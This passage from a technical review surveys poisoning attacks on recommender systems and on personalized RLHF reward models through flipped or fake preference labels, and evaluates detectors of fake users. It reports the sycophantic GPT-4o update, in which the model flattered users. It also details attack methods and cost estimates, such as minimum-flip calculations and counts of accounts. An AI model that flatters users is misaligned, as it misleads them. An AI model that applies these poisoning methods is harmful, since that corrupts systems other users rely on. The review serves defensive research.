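The table below compares the main results. Attack sizes are relative to the number of honest users unless otherwise noted in the row.

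| Study | Dataset | Victim model | Attack size | Attacker's knowledge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Amazon videos | Random walk on a graph | 1% | Algorithm and all ratings | Unpopular target in the top 10 of 5.8% of users, up from 0.01% |
| Zügner and Günnemann | Cora-ML | Graph network for classification | 5% of edges changed | Whole graph, but not the model | Error up from 16.6% to 24.5% |
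| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Epinions | LightGCN | 1% | Model and data | Targets in the top 50 of 0.95% of users |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Epinions | Four contrastive models | 1% | Model and data | Targets in the top 50 of 3.4% to 5.6% of users |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Epinions | SGL (contrastive) | 1% | Model and data | Targets in the top 50 of 2.5% of users, against 1.1% with random profiles |
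| Xie and colleagues | MovieLens | LightGCN | 1% | All interactions, but not the model | Targets in the top 20 of 6.4% of users, up from 4.2% |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books | Matrix factorization | 0.1% | Half of the data, but not the model | Target in the top 20 of 1.1% of the audience, up from zero |
| Li and colleagues | Four datasets | LightGCN | One fake user | Takes part in training | At least 50% exposure for 99% of target users, according to the abstract |

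### What carries over to reward models

CoPL's training loss uses the same formula as LightGCN and its contrastive variants, $-\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$. The two-level attack would therefore work in principle on a preference graph, with fake labels in place of fake clicks.

Click data and preference labels give the formula different inputs. In click data, i is an item the user chose and j is a random item the user never touched. People who would dislike the target leave no record of it, so hardly any data counteracts fake users who click on an unpopular item. A preference label names both a winner and a loser, so honest users who dislike the target can vote against it, which should make it harder to promote. But a fake user can also push a rival response down with the same label that lifts the target. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many honest labels the target pair has, and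 in CoPL's sparser setting the average is only about three.

The account of contrastive learning assumes a few very popular items and a long tail that hardly anyone has seen, but a preference graph may not have such a tail. CoPL has none because it assigns pairs at random, so all responses get similar numbers of labels. Its published loss also has no contrastive term. A chat service where users write their own prompts would have an extreme tail, since most responses would get one label or none.

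Recommenders rank a fixed catalog, whereas a reward model scores text that nobody has labeled. In CoPL, a language model scores new text less accurately than the graph scores labeled text, and some of the attack may be lost between the two. The attack could also spread. If the language model learns that a group likes answers that recommend a certain product, it may apply that preference to thousands of new answers, while a poisoned recommender promotes only the items the attacker picked.

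No formula converts a hit ratio into a change in reward. To enter a top 50 on Epinions, a target has to outscore nearly all of 40,706 items, and whether it does depends on the scores near the cutoff. A reward model might compare only four candidate answers. If the target is tied with another answer for the highest score and poisoning raises its score by 0.3, the predicted probability that the user prefers it to the other answer rises from 50% to 57%, but a system that always returns the highest-scoring answer will now return the target every time. If the target was one point behind, the same increase would not change which answer is returned. The increase could still affect reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model over many rounds toward whatever scores higher.

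Attacks on recommenders usually assume more knowledge than an attacker of a chat service would have. Except for IndirectAD, the strongest results in the table assume access to all interactions or to the model itself. Other users' preference labels are normally private, which should weaken an attack that depends on finding the right neighbors to imitate. But random fillers, which require no such knowledge, still did considerable damage on Fang's sparse video data.

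Like developers of recommenders, developers of preference graphs have reason to add contrastive learning because their users give few labels. If they add it, they should run the same promotion attack on rarely labeled responses, with and without the contrastive term, before concluding from steady accuracy that the change is safe.

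## Estimating how many false labels change a reward model

Experiments on ordinary reward models are easier to apply to personalized ones than results from recommender systems are, because the false data are preference labels and the damage is a changed score or answer. But ordinary reward models treat all users alike, so the results apply most directly to the parameters that a personalized system shares between users.

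### Promoting the lowest-scoring response

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who could flip a limited number of labels but not change the responses. They chose the hardest targets, promoting the response that a clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

Some of the attacks used gradients to estimate how each flip would affect the target's score after retraining, much like the two-level attacks on recommenders. Others ranked pairs by how closely the losing response resembled the target and flipped the closest ones, which teaches the model to prefer responses like the target. The most basic ranking attack needs no knowledge of the reward model. Even so, ranking often worked about as well as using gradients, and it worked much better on product comments.

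The table gives the best promotion results. Success is how often the target wins when compared with another response, so 50% means the attack moved the target from last place to the middle.

| Task | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon product comments, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon product comments, neural network | 5% | 100% |
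| Amazon product comments, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari video games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The chatbot figure amounts to about 90 flipped labels in a dataset of 30,000, but it comes from a single run on data that made the attack easier. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so many answers are identical or very similar to the target, and flipping their labels was highly effective. On a chat service where every answer is new, an attacker would probably need more flips.

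With 1% of labels flipped, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on the poisoned rewards gave a randomly chosen target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Overall accuracy on test labels changed little, as in the attacks on recommenders.

If adding a false label has half the effect of flipping an existing one, fake users would need about 180 labels for the chatbot attack, or 23 accounts with 8 labels each. Paid annotators have far more influence than these fake users. Wu and colleagues point out that the full version of the chatbot dataset has about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it.

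### Why filtering did little

Wu and colleagues also tried four existing defenses. Spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift remove data that look anomalous. A loss-based filter trains a model, removes the labels that the model fits worst, and trains again. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels, which limits the influence of any one label, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

On chatbot answers, Meta-Sift was too slow to use, and the other three made no significant difference even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of labels. With 10% of the Amazon labels flipped, however, ALIBI cut the success of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and of demotion attacks to about 40%. The loss-based filter performed poorly even though the researchers set it to remove 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had flipped, an advantage no operator would have.

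Filters of this kind look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, so in a personalized system they would probably discard honest users with rare tastes, whom personalization is supposed to serve. Wu's team recommends collecting a few labels from each of many annotators and taking a majority vote on every pair. Personalized services already spread their labels over many accounts, but with open registration one attacker can create several. Majority votes would also erase the disagreements between users that these services are meant to learn from.

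Newer defenses come with guarantees. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its algorithms drop or down-weight some preference pairs, and the paper bounds the remaining error in the training gradient for any attack of up to K flips. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adapt during training, and applies its guarantees to a linear reward model trained on helpfulness ratings. Both papers train one model for everyone, so neither guarantee protects a particular group of users.

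### Finding the smallest number of flips

An experiment can show that a certain number of flipped labels is enough to change a reward model, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum number for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that the attacker can see every label.

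Suppose $d_i$ lists the differences in features between the two responses in pair i, and $\theta_i$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. Setting the slope of the Bradley-Terry-Luce loss to zero shows that training finds the weights r for which

$$\sum_i \sigma(r \cdot d_i)\, d_i = \sum_i \theta_i\, d_i$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The labels appear only in the sum on the right, which has one total for each feature. With 8 features and 80,000 labels, any two sets of labels that give the same eight totals therefore train the same model.

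An attacker who already has a set of false labels $\theta^A$ that works can look for a cheaper set with the same totals. If $\theta^O$ are the original labels and $\zeta$ are the changes to them, the problem is

$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \zeta_i d_i = \sum_i (\theta^A_i - \theta^O_i)\, d_i, \quad 0 \le \theta^O_i + \zeta_i \le 1$$

This problem is convex, so a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it. Attackers of graph recommenders can't rely on this and have to use approximate searches. However, the method allows fractional changes to labels, which the attacker has to round afterward.

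### An example with two features

Suppose a reward model knows only how concise and how formal a response is, and learns from 90 pairs with one label each.

| Pairs | Difference in conciseness | Difference in formality | Labels for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 narrow pairs | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 wide pairs | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 40 formality pairs | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The best-fitting weights are $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, for conciseness and 0 for formality. They predict that users choose the more concise response in 75% of narrow pairs and 90% of wide ones, which matches the labels exactly.

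An attacker who wants conciseness to count for less flips eight narrow labels that favored the concise response and four formality labels, two in each direction. The formality flips cancel out. The conciseness total falls from 48 to 40, and the weight on conciseness falls from 1.10 to 0.53. The model now predicts that users choose the more concise response in 63% of narrow pairs.

The attacker could have produced exactly the same weights with four flips instead of twelve. Each flipped label on a wide pair lowers the conciseness total by 2, so four of them lower it by 8. Four is the minimum, because no flip changes the total by more than 2.

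Kusaka and colleagues prove a general lower bound that follows the same reasoning. If $\Delta = \theta^A - \theta^O$ is the original attack and P is a projection that removes the part of it with no effect on the trained weights, the minimum number of flips is at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert_2^2}{\max_i |(P\Delta)_i|}$$

In the example, this is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the bound is exact. Their upper bound combines the original attack with its projected version and never exceeds the number of false labels in the original attack. Here it gives 12, which is not helpful. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) derives a similar lower bound for DPO. The number of flips must be at least the size of the required gradient change divided by $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the training setting that determines how far one flip can shift the gradient.

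With a third feature, the attacker would have to change more labels. Suppose that the first response in every wide pair also contains code and that the model has a weight for code. Flipping four wide labels would now change that weight too. To reach the same scores, the attacker would have to change the equivalent of about 4.8 narrow labels and 1.6 wide ones, or 6.4 in total. Kusaka's team proves that, as long as training leaves the features fixed, adding features never reduces the number of labels an attacker has to change to reach a given set of scores.

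### Savings on real language models

With artificial data, the method began to need fewer flipped labels once there were about five times as many labels as features. The reduction was much smaller on real language models than in the toy example. Kusaka and colleagues started from an earlier attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, then used DPO to train three models with between 3,072 and 5,120 features.

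On a dataset of 160,800 labels, the method reduced the number of flips needed by 20% to 30%, from 5% of labels to between 3.5% and 4%. On a dataset of 73,907 labels, it reduced the number by 8% to 13%. It did not reduce the number on a third dataset, which had fewer labels than features.

Some of the reduction also came from weakening the attack. On the largest dataset, the smallest model's answers grew by 55% under the original attack but by only 27% under the reduced one. One likely reason is that DPO changed the features during training, while the calculation treated them as fixed.

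### Whether small shared representations inherit the weakness

Personalized reward models often describe responses with only a few shared features, so a small number of false labels might be enough to poison them. This is probably true of some shared parameters but not all. That conclusion is an inference from the mathematics, and no experiment has tested it.

The most vulnerable design fits a single set of weights on a few features to all users' labels. Eldagla and colleagues do this for the population part of each user's weights. Against this design, an attacker has to match only a few totals and can choose among tens of thousands of labels to do it.

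Learning the features themselves takes many more parameters. In the usual structure, as Kang describes it, a shared function computes the features from a fixed embedding of each response. If that function is a matrix that reduces 4,096 numbers to 8, it has 32,768 parameters. 80,000 labels would then give 2.4 per parameter, fewer than the five at which Kusaka's method began to save flips on artificial data. The comparison is rough, because the theorem does not cover models that learn features and personal weights together.

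Ryan and colleagues built their own version of PAL, the prototype model from Chen and colleagues. Their version scores a response by multiplying its position in the shared space by the user's weighted average of the prototypes. If an attacker moved one prototype, the average for a user who gives it a weight of 0.7 would move by 70% of the shift, while users who give it no weight would be unaffected. The attacker could also distort the shared map that places responses in this space, which would affect every user.

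Having only a few features also limits what an attacker can achieve. The model in the example can learn to give conciseness less weight, but it can't learn to favor a particular product, because neither of its features reflects which product a response recommends. An operator could therefore first test for the harmful preferences that the shared features can express.

### Changing a language model through ordinary ratings

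Flipping stored labels requires access that most users don't have. Hillel and colleagues tested an attack that an ordinary user could carry out. The attacker wrote prompts that led the model to give a chosen false or harmful answer some of the time, and rated that answer positively whenever it appeared. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, on a mixture of these ratings and ordinary ones, mainly using KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons.

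They first established an upper bound by placing false examples directly in the training data, which no ordinary user could do. The table compares the results of this privileged attack with those for ordinary users. In all four rows, the training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

| Attacker and goal | Poisoned choice, multiple choice | Poisoned answer, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged, invented facts | 97% | 93% |
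| Ordinary user, invented facts | 51–65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Ordinary user, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The ordinary user's attack often changed which statement the model picked from a list, but rarely changed its open-ended output. The exception was insecure code, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and only had to use it more often. For invented facts, the false claim appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers, even when half of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The attack did not noticeably lower scores on a test of general knowledge.

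The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. An attacker could submit that many ratings from 13 accounts with 8 ratings each. If the pattern holds beyond 10,000 ordinary ratings, the most the experiments included, having more honest users does not by itself make a service safer.

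The effects were much weaker with DPO than with KTO. Hillel's team reports 5% for open-ended answers and 11% for multiple choice, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. The team calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but judging by the numbers, the training method seems to make a large difference.

The training data in these experiments did not record who gave each rating, so the model could not treat the attacker's ratings as one person's taste. A personalized reward model could do this, which might contain some of the damage.

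### Poisoning with honest labels

An attacker may not need to submit any false labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents BadReward, an attack on systems that generate images from text. In one version, the attacker submits pairs of images and honest annotators choose between them. The attacker slightly alters the better-looking image in each pair so that it still seems ordinary, but the reward model's image encoder represents it as if it contained a target concept. Annotators prefer this image for its visible quality, and the reward model learns to reward the concept.

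Clean reward models generally scored the target concept higher in about half of comparisons, while poisoned ones scored it higher in all or nearly all. The resulting image generators produced the concept in up to 96.88% of tests. The attacker needs to know which encoder the reward model uses, but many systems use the same few public encoders.

Checks on annotators would not reveal this attack, because their labels are sincere. The attack depends on who supplies the responses, so it mainly threatens services that let users upload content for others to rate. A chat service whose own model writes every response is less exposed. Duan's team tested only images, so it is unclear how well the method would work on text.

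### The GPT-4o update

Pooled feedback has also changed a widely used model without any attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

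The ratings presumably reflected what people liked in the moment, so this was not poisoning. But the episode shows that feedback from some users can change the answers everyone gets, including people who never rated anything. We can't tell from it how many ratings that takes, because several changes happened at once and OpenAI did not publish the number or weight of the ratings.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A trial that measures success by user approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that users approve of. It could also miss poisoning if the participants included fake accounts that approved of the poisoned model.

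### Direct evidence on personalized reward models

Searches of the research literature since 2025 found no poisoning test of a personalized reward model, although one may exist. Estimates for these models therefore have to combine results from other systems with what is known about each model's design.

| Design | Closest evidence | Main reason the result could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Personal weights on shared features (LoRe) | Minimum-cost flipping | Fake users' own weights may absorb part of the false signal |
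| Prototypes (PAL) | Minimum-cost flipping | A shifted prototype affects users in proportion to their mixing weights |
| Learned user embeddings (variational preference learning) | Attacks on neural reward models | The model may learn to separate fake users from honest ones |
| Shared low-rank adapters (P-ShareLoRA) | Ratings attacks on language models | Each user has thousands of personal parameters |
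| Preference graph (CoPL) | Attacks on graph recommenders | A language model, not the graph, scores new text |

In federated training, users' devices send model updates instead of labels, so a fake user could also tamper with the updates directly. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts variational preference learning to this kind of training.

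A model may also be less personalized than its design suggests. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines posterior collapse, a failure of variational preference learning in which the user embeddings stop carrying information about users. The embeddings separated two kinds of user in a simple dataset about pets, but merged into a single cluster on the more complex UF-P data. A collapsed model scores responses the same way for every user, so results for ordinary reward models should apply to it almost unchanged. An operator can check for collapse by reversing all of a user's labels before the model computes the embedding, then seeing whether the scores change.

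When a model does tell users apart, personalization could either keep an attack from reaching other users or concentrate its effect on a smaller group. Suppose 1,600 of the 80,000 honest labels in the example threat model concern the kind of answer the attacker wants to promote, and 30% of those labels favor it. A hundred fake users each add eight labels: four false ones, and four that imitate a group making up a tenth of honest users.

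In a single model for everyone, support for the target rises from 30% to 44%, so the majority still rejects it. A model that learns each group's preferences separately may instead assign the fake users to the group they imitate. That group has only 160 honest labels on such answers, 48 of them in favor. The fake users would add 400 labels in favor, raising support within the group from 30% to 80% without affecting other groups. If the model assigned the fake users to a group of their own, no honest user would be harmed.

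If pairs were assigned at random, the fake users would add only about 16 labels on such answers, which would raise support within the imitated group to just 36%.

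## Detecting fake and coordinated users

Fake users do the most harm to a group when they imitate its members, which also makes them hard to detect. Detectors built for recommender systems look for ratings that deviate from other users' ratings, profiles that are too similar, unusual graph structures, and suspicious account or timing data. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector on a personalized reward model.

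Researchers describe a detector by its detection rate, or recall (the share of fake users it flags), and its false alarm rate (the share of honest users it flags). An operator also needs to know the detector's precision, the share of flagged users who are fake.

### Ratings that deviate from the average

Chirita and colleagues proposed the first detector of fake profiles, according to *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems*. One of its two measures was rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

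$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u} \sum_{i} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar{r}_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of items that user u rated, $r_{u,i}$ is u's rating of item i, $\bar{r}_i$ is the item's average rating and $n_i$ is how many ratings it has. Dividing by $n_i$ gives the most weight to rarely rated items. The measure relies on the tendency of fake profiles to deviate a lot on the target item and little on everything else, which *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) describes.

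Suppose each user rates eight films, and each popular film has 100 ratings. The obscure film has three honest ratings that average 2.33.

| User | Popular films | Obscure film | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary tastes | Eight, each 1 star from the average | Not rated | 0.010 |
| Single fake user | Seven, each 0.2 stars from the average | 5 stars (new average 3.00) | 0.064 |
| Honest fan of the obscure film | Seven, each 1 star from the average | 5 stars (new average 3.00) | 0.071 |
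| One of 100 fake users | Seven, each 0.2 stars from the average | 5 stars (new average 4.92) | 0.002 |

The single fake user scores six times as high as the ordinary honest user, as intended, but the honest fan scores even higher. When 100 fake users attack together, they raise the film's average to their own rating, so each of them has the lowest score in the table.

Profile measures also need long profiles. Yang (2015) reviewed earlier detectors in *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* and concluded that they performed poorly when there were few fake users or when each rated few items. Fake users can also become less conspicuous by rating the target one step below the maximum.

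Preference labels make the problem worse. In CoPL's sparser setting, an average pair has about three labels, so almost every pair is like an obscure film with few ratings. If two people prefer a and one prefers b, the dissenter deviates from the average by 2/3 and each of the others by 1/3. A score built from eight such deviations would mostly reflect chance.

Supervised detectors learn how to weigh several measures from examples of known fake users. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) used RDMA and related measures to train a separate classifier for each attack it tested. Operators can rarely do the same, because they would need to know which attack to expect and have labeled examples of it.

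### Profiles that resemble each other

Chirita's second measure was a user's average correlation with their most similar neighbors. Fake users made from one template correlate strongly with each other. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, combined this measure with RDMA and then looked for target items that the suspicious profiles shared.

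Unsupervised detectors need no labeled examples. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, developed two because earlier detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. One well-known approach uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a table of ratings. Honest users have strong likes and dislikes that they share with some people and not others, so they contribute to these directions. Fake users who rate most items near the average contribute very little, so the detector flags the users who contribute least.

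This approach requires the operator to estimate in advance how many fake users there are, as Yang points out. It also can't handle missing ratings, according to *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments*, so it suits only dense tables, whereas preference data are extremely sparse.

Similarity is also weak evidence of coordination when profiles are short. Suppose 10,000 honest users answer the same eight opening questions, choosing between two answers at random each time. There are 256 possible sets of answers, so about 39 users give each one. If 100 fake users all submit the same set, its count rises to about 139. The operator can see that something is wrong but can't tell from the labels which 39 users are honest. Real answers would not be spread so evenly across the possible sets, so even the surplus would be harder to notice.

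If a service assigns pairs at random, as in CoPL, users label too few of the same pairs for an operator to compare their labels directly. A user with 8 labels shares a pair with only about 25 of 10,000 others. The operator would instead have to compare the embeddings the model has learned, which the attack may already have changed.

### Dense groups in the graph

When coordinated users can choose what to rate, they tend to choose the same things, which creates a dense block of edges in a graph of their ratings. The detector GAGE builds a graph of relationships between users, learns an embedding for each user and clusters the embeddings. According to the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, another detector, NFGCN-TIA, first removes the ordinary relationships and then trains a graph network on what remains.

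Honest people also form dense groups. *CABAL* (2026) measured this by simulating academic peer review with the same reviewers, with and without collusion. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and colluders secretly agree to bid on each other's. At the lower of two collusion rates, three methods for finding dense groups each caught about 2 of 18 colluders. At the higher rate, each caught about 12 of 47, and 60% to 74% of the reviewers they flagged were colluders.

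One of the methods flagged 12 of the designated colluders when they colluded and 14 when they bid honestly, so despite that precision, it had found people with shared interests. Another method caught more colluders only because it flagged a broad central part of the graph.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) considers four types of detector, based on bidding frequency, dense groups, cycles of mutual favors and mismatched expertise. In its simulation, no single detector distinguished a colluder who took precautions against all four from an honest reviewer. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that detectors that rely on fixed rules also become outdated as attackers adapt.

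### SIM and irregular embeddings

An operator can also look for an attack's targets instead of the attackers. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found contrastive recommenders easy to poison also introduced a defense for them called Spectral Irregularity Mitigation (SIM).

SIM finds the leading directions of variation among the item embeddings and rebuilds each embedding from those directions alone. The reconstruction error for item i is

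$$\epsilon_i = \lVert z_i - \hat{z}_i \rVert$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding and $\hat{z}_i$ is the rebuilt version. Most honest items follow common patterns of taste and have small errors. An attack connects the target to an unnaturally broad set of users, which pulls its embedding away from those patterns. SIM flags an item if

$$\epsilon_i \ge \mu + \gamma s$$

where $\mu$ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the errors and $\gamma$ sets the threshold. For example, suppose embeddings have three entries and the leading directions cover the first two. An item at (3, 4, 0.1) has an error of 0.1, and an item at (1, 1, 2) has an error of 2. With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\gamma$ = 1, the threshold is 0.7, so SIM flags only the second item.

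For each flagged item, SIM finds the users whose embeddings are most similar to the item's and adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes them apart. It doesn't delete flagged items, since some are legitimate. It repeats the detection after every pass through the training data.

The table shows results for XSimGCL, a contrastive recommender, under the CLeaR attack. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers deleted every flagged item and retrained the model.

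| Dataset | Interactions per user | Users shown a target, without SIM | Users shown a target, with SIM | Recall without SIM | Recall with SIM | Recall after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 285 | 0.36% | 0% | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| Gowalla | 30 | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.175 |
| Epinions | 6.5 | 1.64% | 1.44% | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.226 |

On DouBan, SIM eliminated the targets' exposure, but the attack had reached only about ten of 2,831 users. On Epinions, the attack reached about 770 users, and SIM protected fewer than 100 of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that pushing a flagged item away from its closest users may break genuine links, which are already rare in sparse data. The Epinions result is the most relevant here because its users have about as many interactions as a typical user of a personalized reward model has labels.

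SIM flagged all ten targets on every dataset, but deleting the flagged items also lowered recall by 6% to 13%, presumably because many of them were legitimate. If the errors followed a bell curve, a threshold of $\gamma$ = 1, which the researchers used in some tests, would flag about 16% of items. On Epinions, that would be 6,500 items, including the ten targets.

SIM may not work on a model like CoPL, whose published loss has no contrastive term. In recommenders without such a term, a single direction often dominates the embeddings, so even honest items have large reconstruction errors. Also, none of the attacks in the study was designed to evade SIM.

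### Learning recommendations and fraud scores together

An operator who runs a detector before training must decide which users are fake without knowing what the recommender will learn. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead presents GraphRfi, a system that trains the detector and the recommender together.

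A graph network predicts ratings, and a classifier uses the same user embeddings to estimate each user's probability of being a fraudster. Each part informs the other. The average squared error in predicting a user's ratings becomes evidence for the classifier, on the theory that honest people are more predictable. The classifier's output then determines how much the user's ratings count:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{(u,i) \in E} P(u \text{ is genuine})\,(\hat{r}_{u,i} - r_{u,i})^2$$

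where E is the set of observed ratings and $\hat{r}_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating. The system also uses account data, such as the number of days between a user's first and last ratings and how unevenly the ratings are spread over time.

| Dataset | Users | Share of fraudsters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 32,393 | 30% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Amazon films and TV | 12,630 | 30% | 96.7% | 98.6% |

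On Yelp, GraphRfi's rating error was 0.8% lower than ordinary matrix factorization's when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5% lower when it contained all of them.

The detection results are less impressive than they look because nobody knew for certain who the fraudsters were. The Yelp labels came from Yelp's own filter for fake reviews. On Amazon, users counted as honest if more than 70% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful" and as fraudsters if fewer than 30% were. A sincere reviewer with unpopular opinions could therefore count as a fraudster. GraphRfi's input features also include the ratio of helpful votes, which would nearly determine the Amazon labels.

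In Wang and colleagues' tests, GraphRfi was the next most effective defense against CLeaR after SIM, and it shared SIM's weakness. It reduced the targets' exposure from 0.36% to 0.03% of users on DouBan, but only from 1.64% to 1.48% on Epinions.

In a personalized reward model, using prediction error as evidence of fraud would penalize honest users with rare tastes, and the model would then learn even less about them.

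### Why most flagged users may be honest

Precision depends heavily on how common fake users are. If r is the share of fake users, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 users are fake, and a detector flags 90% of fake users and 5% of honest ones. It flags 90 fake users and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the users it flags are fake. Raising this precision to 50% would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%. Raising it to 90% would require a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with about ten honest users flagged.

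GraphRfi's published precision comes from data in which 30% of users were fraudsters. If its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same but only 1% of users were fraudsters, its precision would fall to about 68% on Yelp and 41% on Amazon.

In a more recent comparison, *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on film ratings, news clicks and clothing purchases, with one fake user for every hundred honest ones. The table shows the range of each detector's averages across the three datasets, along with the precision these rates imply.

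| Detector | What it looks for | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Similar profiles | 21–34% | 17–44% | About 1% |
| GAGE | Clusters in a user graph | 40–89% | 5–25% | 2–14% |
| DGA-MFCA | Coordinated behavior | 59–81% | 8–17% | 5–8% |
| CBS | Suspicion that spreads through the graph | 77–95% | 1.6–1.8% | 30–37% |
| Llama-3-70B | Odd combinations of items | 86–93% | 0.7–2.3% | 29–56% |
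| SemanticShield | Odd combinations of items | 99–100% | 0.07–0.5% | 66–93% |

The last two detectors first select users who closely resemble someone else or mostly choose unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything each of these users chose and judges whether a real person would make those choices. Li and colleagues trained SemanticShield, a small model, for this task on examples of the same six attack methods as in the main test. It also caught 97% to 100% of fake users from two attacks it had not been trained on.

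An operator could try the same approach on preference labels by having a language model read the responses each user preferred. This would probably work best against fake users whose filler labels are random, but a fake user who labels seven pairs as a programmer would and the eighth falsely would look coherent.

### Fake users who look more typical than real ones

Detectors that look for unusual users fail if fake users are less unusual than real ones. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DLDA, an attack designed to create such fake users. It uses a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DLDA steers this process toward the target item and the tastes of real users who chose it, and a separate term keeps the fake users from resembling each other too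 closely.

The attacker had a quarter of the interaction data and no access to the recommender. On a small MovieLens dataset, DLDA raised the hit ratio for unpopular targets in LightGCN's top 50 from 1.0% to 2.2%, compared with 1.8% for the best earlier attack. The researchers also measured how far each user's embedding was from the center of the population, adjusted for how much users normally vary in each direction.

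| Group | Average distance from the center | Variance of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.63 | 0.345 |
| CLeaR | 1.59 | 0.847 |
| AUSH, an earlier generator | 1.03 | 0.005 |
| DLDA | 1.13 | 0.029 |

A detector that flagged the most distant users would flag many real people before any of DLDA's fake users. However, the fake users' distances vary only about a twelfth as much as real users' distances, so the fake users may be suspiciously uniform as a group. The evidence for both points is limited, because the test had only about nine fake users and reported scores, not the share of fakes that a working detector would catch.

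The agent-based attack from Nguyen and colleagues has a formal stealth constraint that limits how anomalous the fake profiles may be compared with honest ones. A detector's results against older attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well it will do against an attacker who can test profiles against a similar detector. SemanticShield's tests did not include DLDA.

### Removing, down-weighting or reviewing flagged users

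The operator still has to decide what to do with the 585 flagged users in the base-rate example. The table assumes that every user normally has the same influence on the model and that human reviewers judge nine out of ten cases correctly.

| Response | Fake users' share of all influence | Honest influence lost, in users |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0% | 0 |
| Remove everyone flagged | 0.1% | 495 |
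| Reduce flagged users' weight to 0.2 | 0.3% | 396 |
| Weight flagged users by their chance of being honest (0.85) | 0.9% | 76 |
| Review everyone flagged and remove confirmed fakes | 0.2% | 50 |

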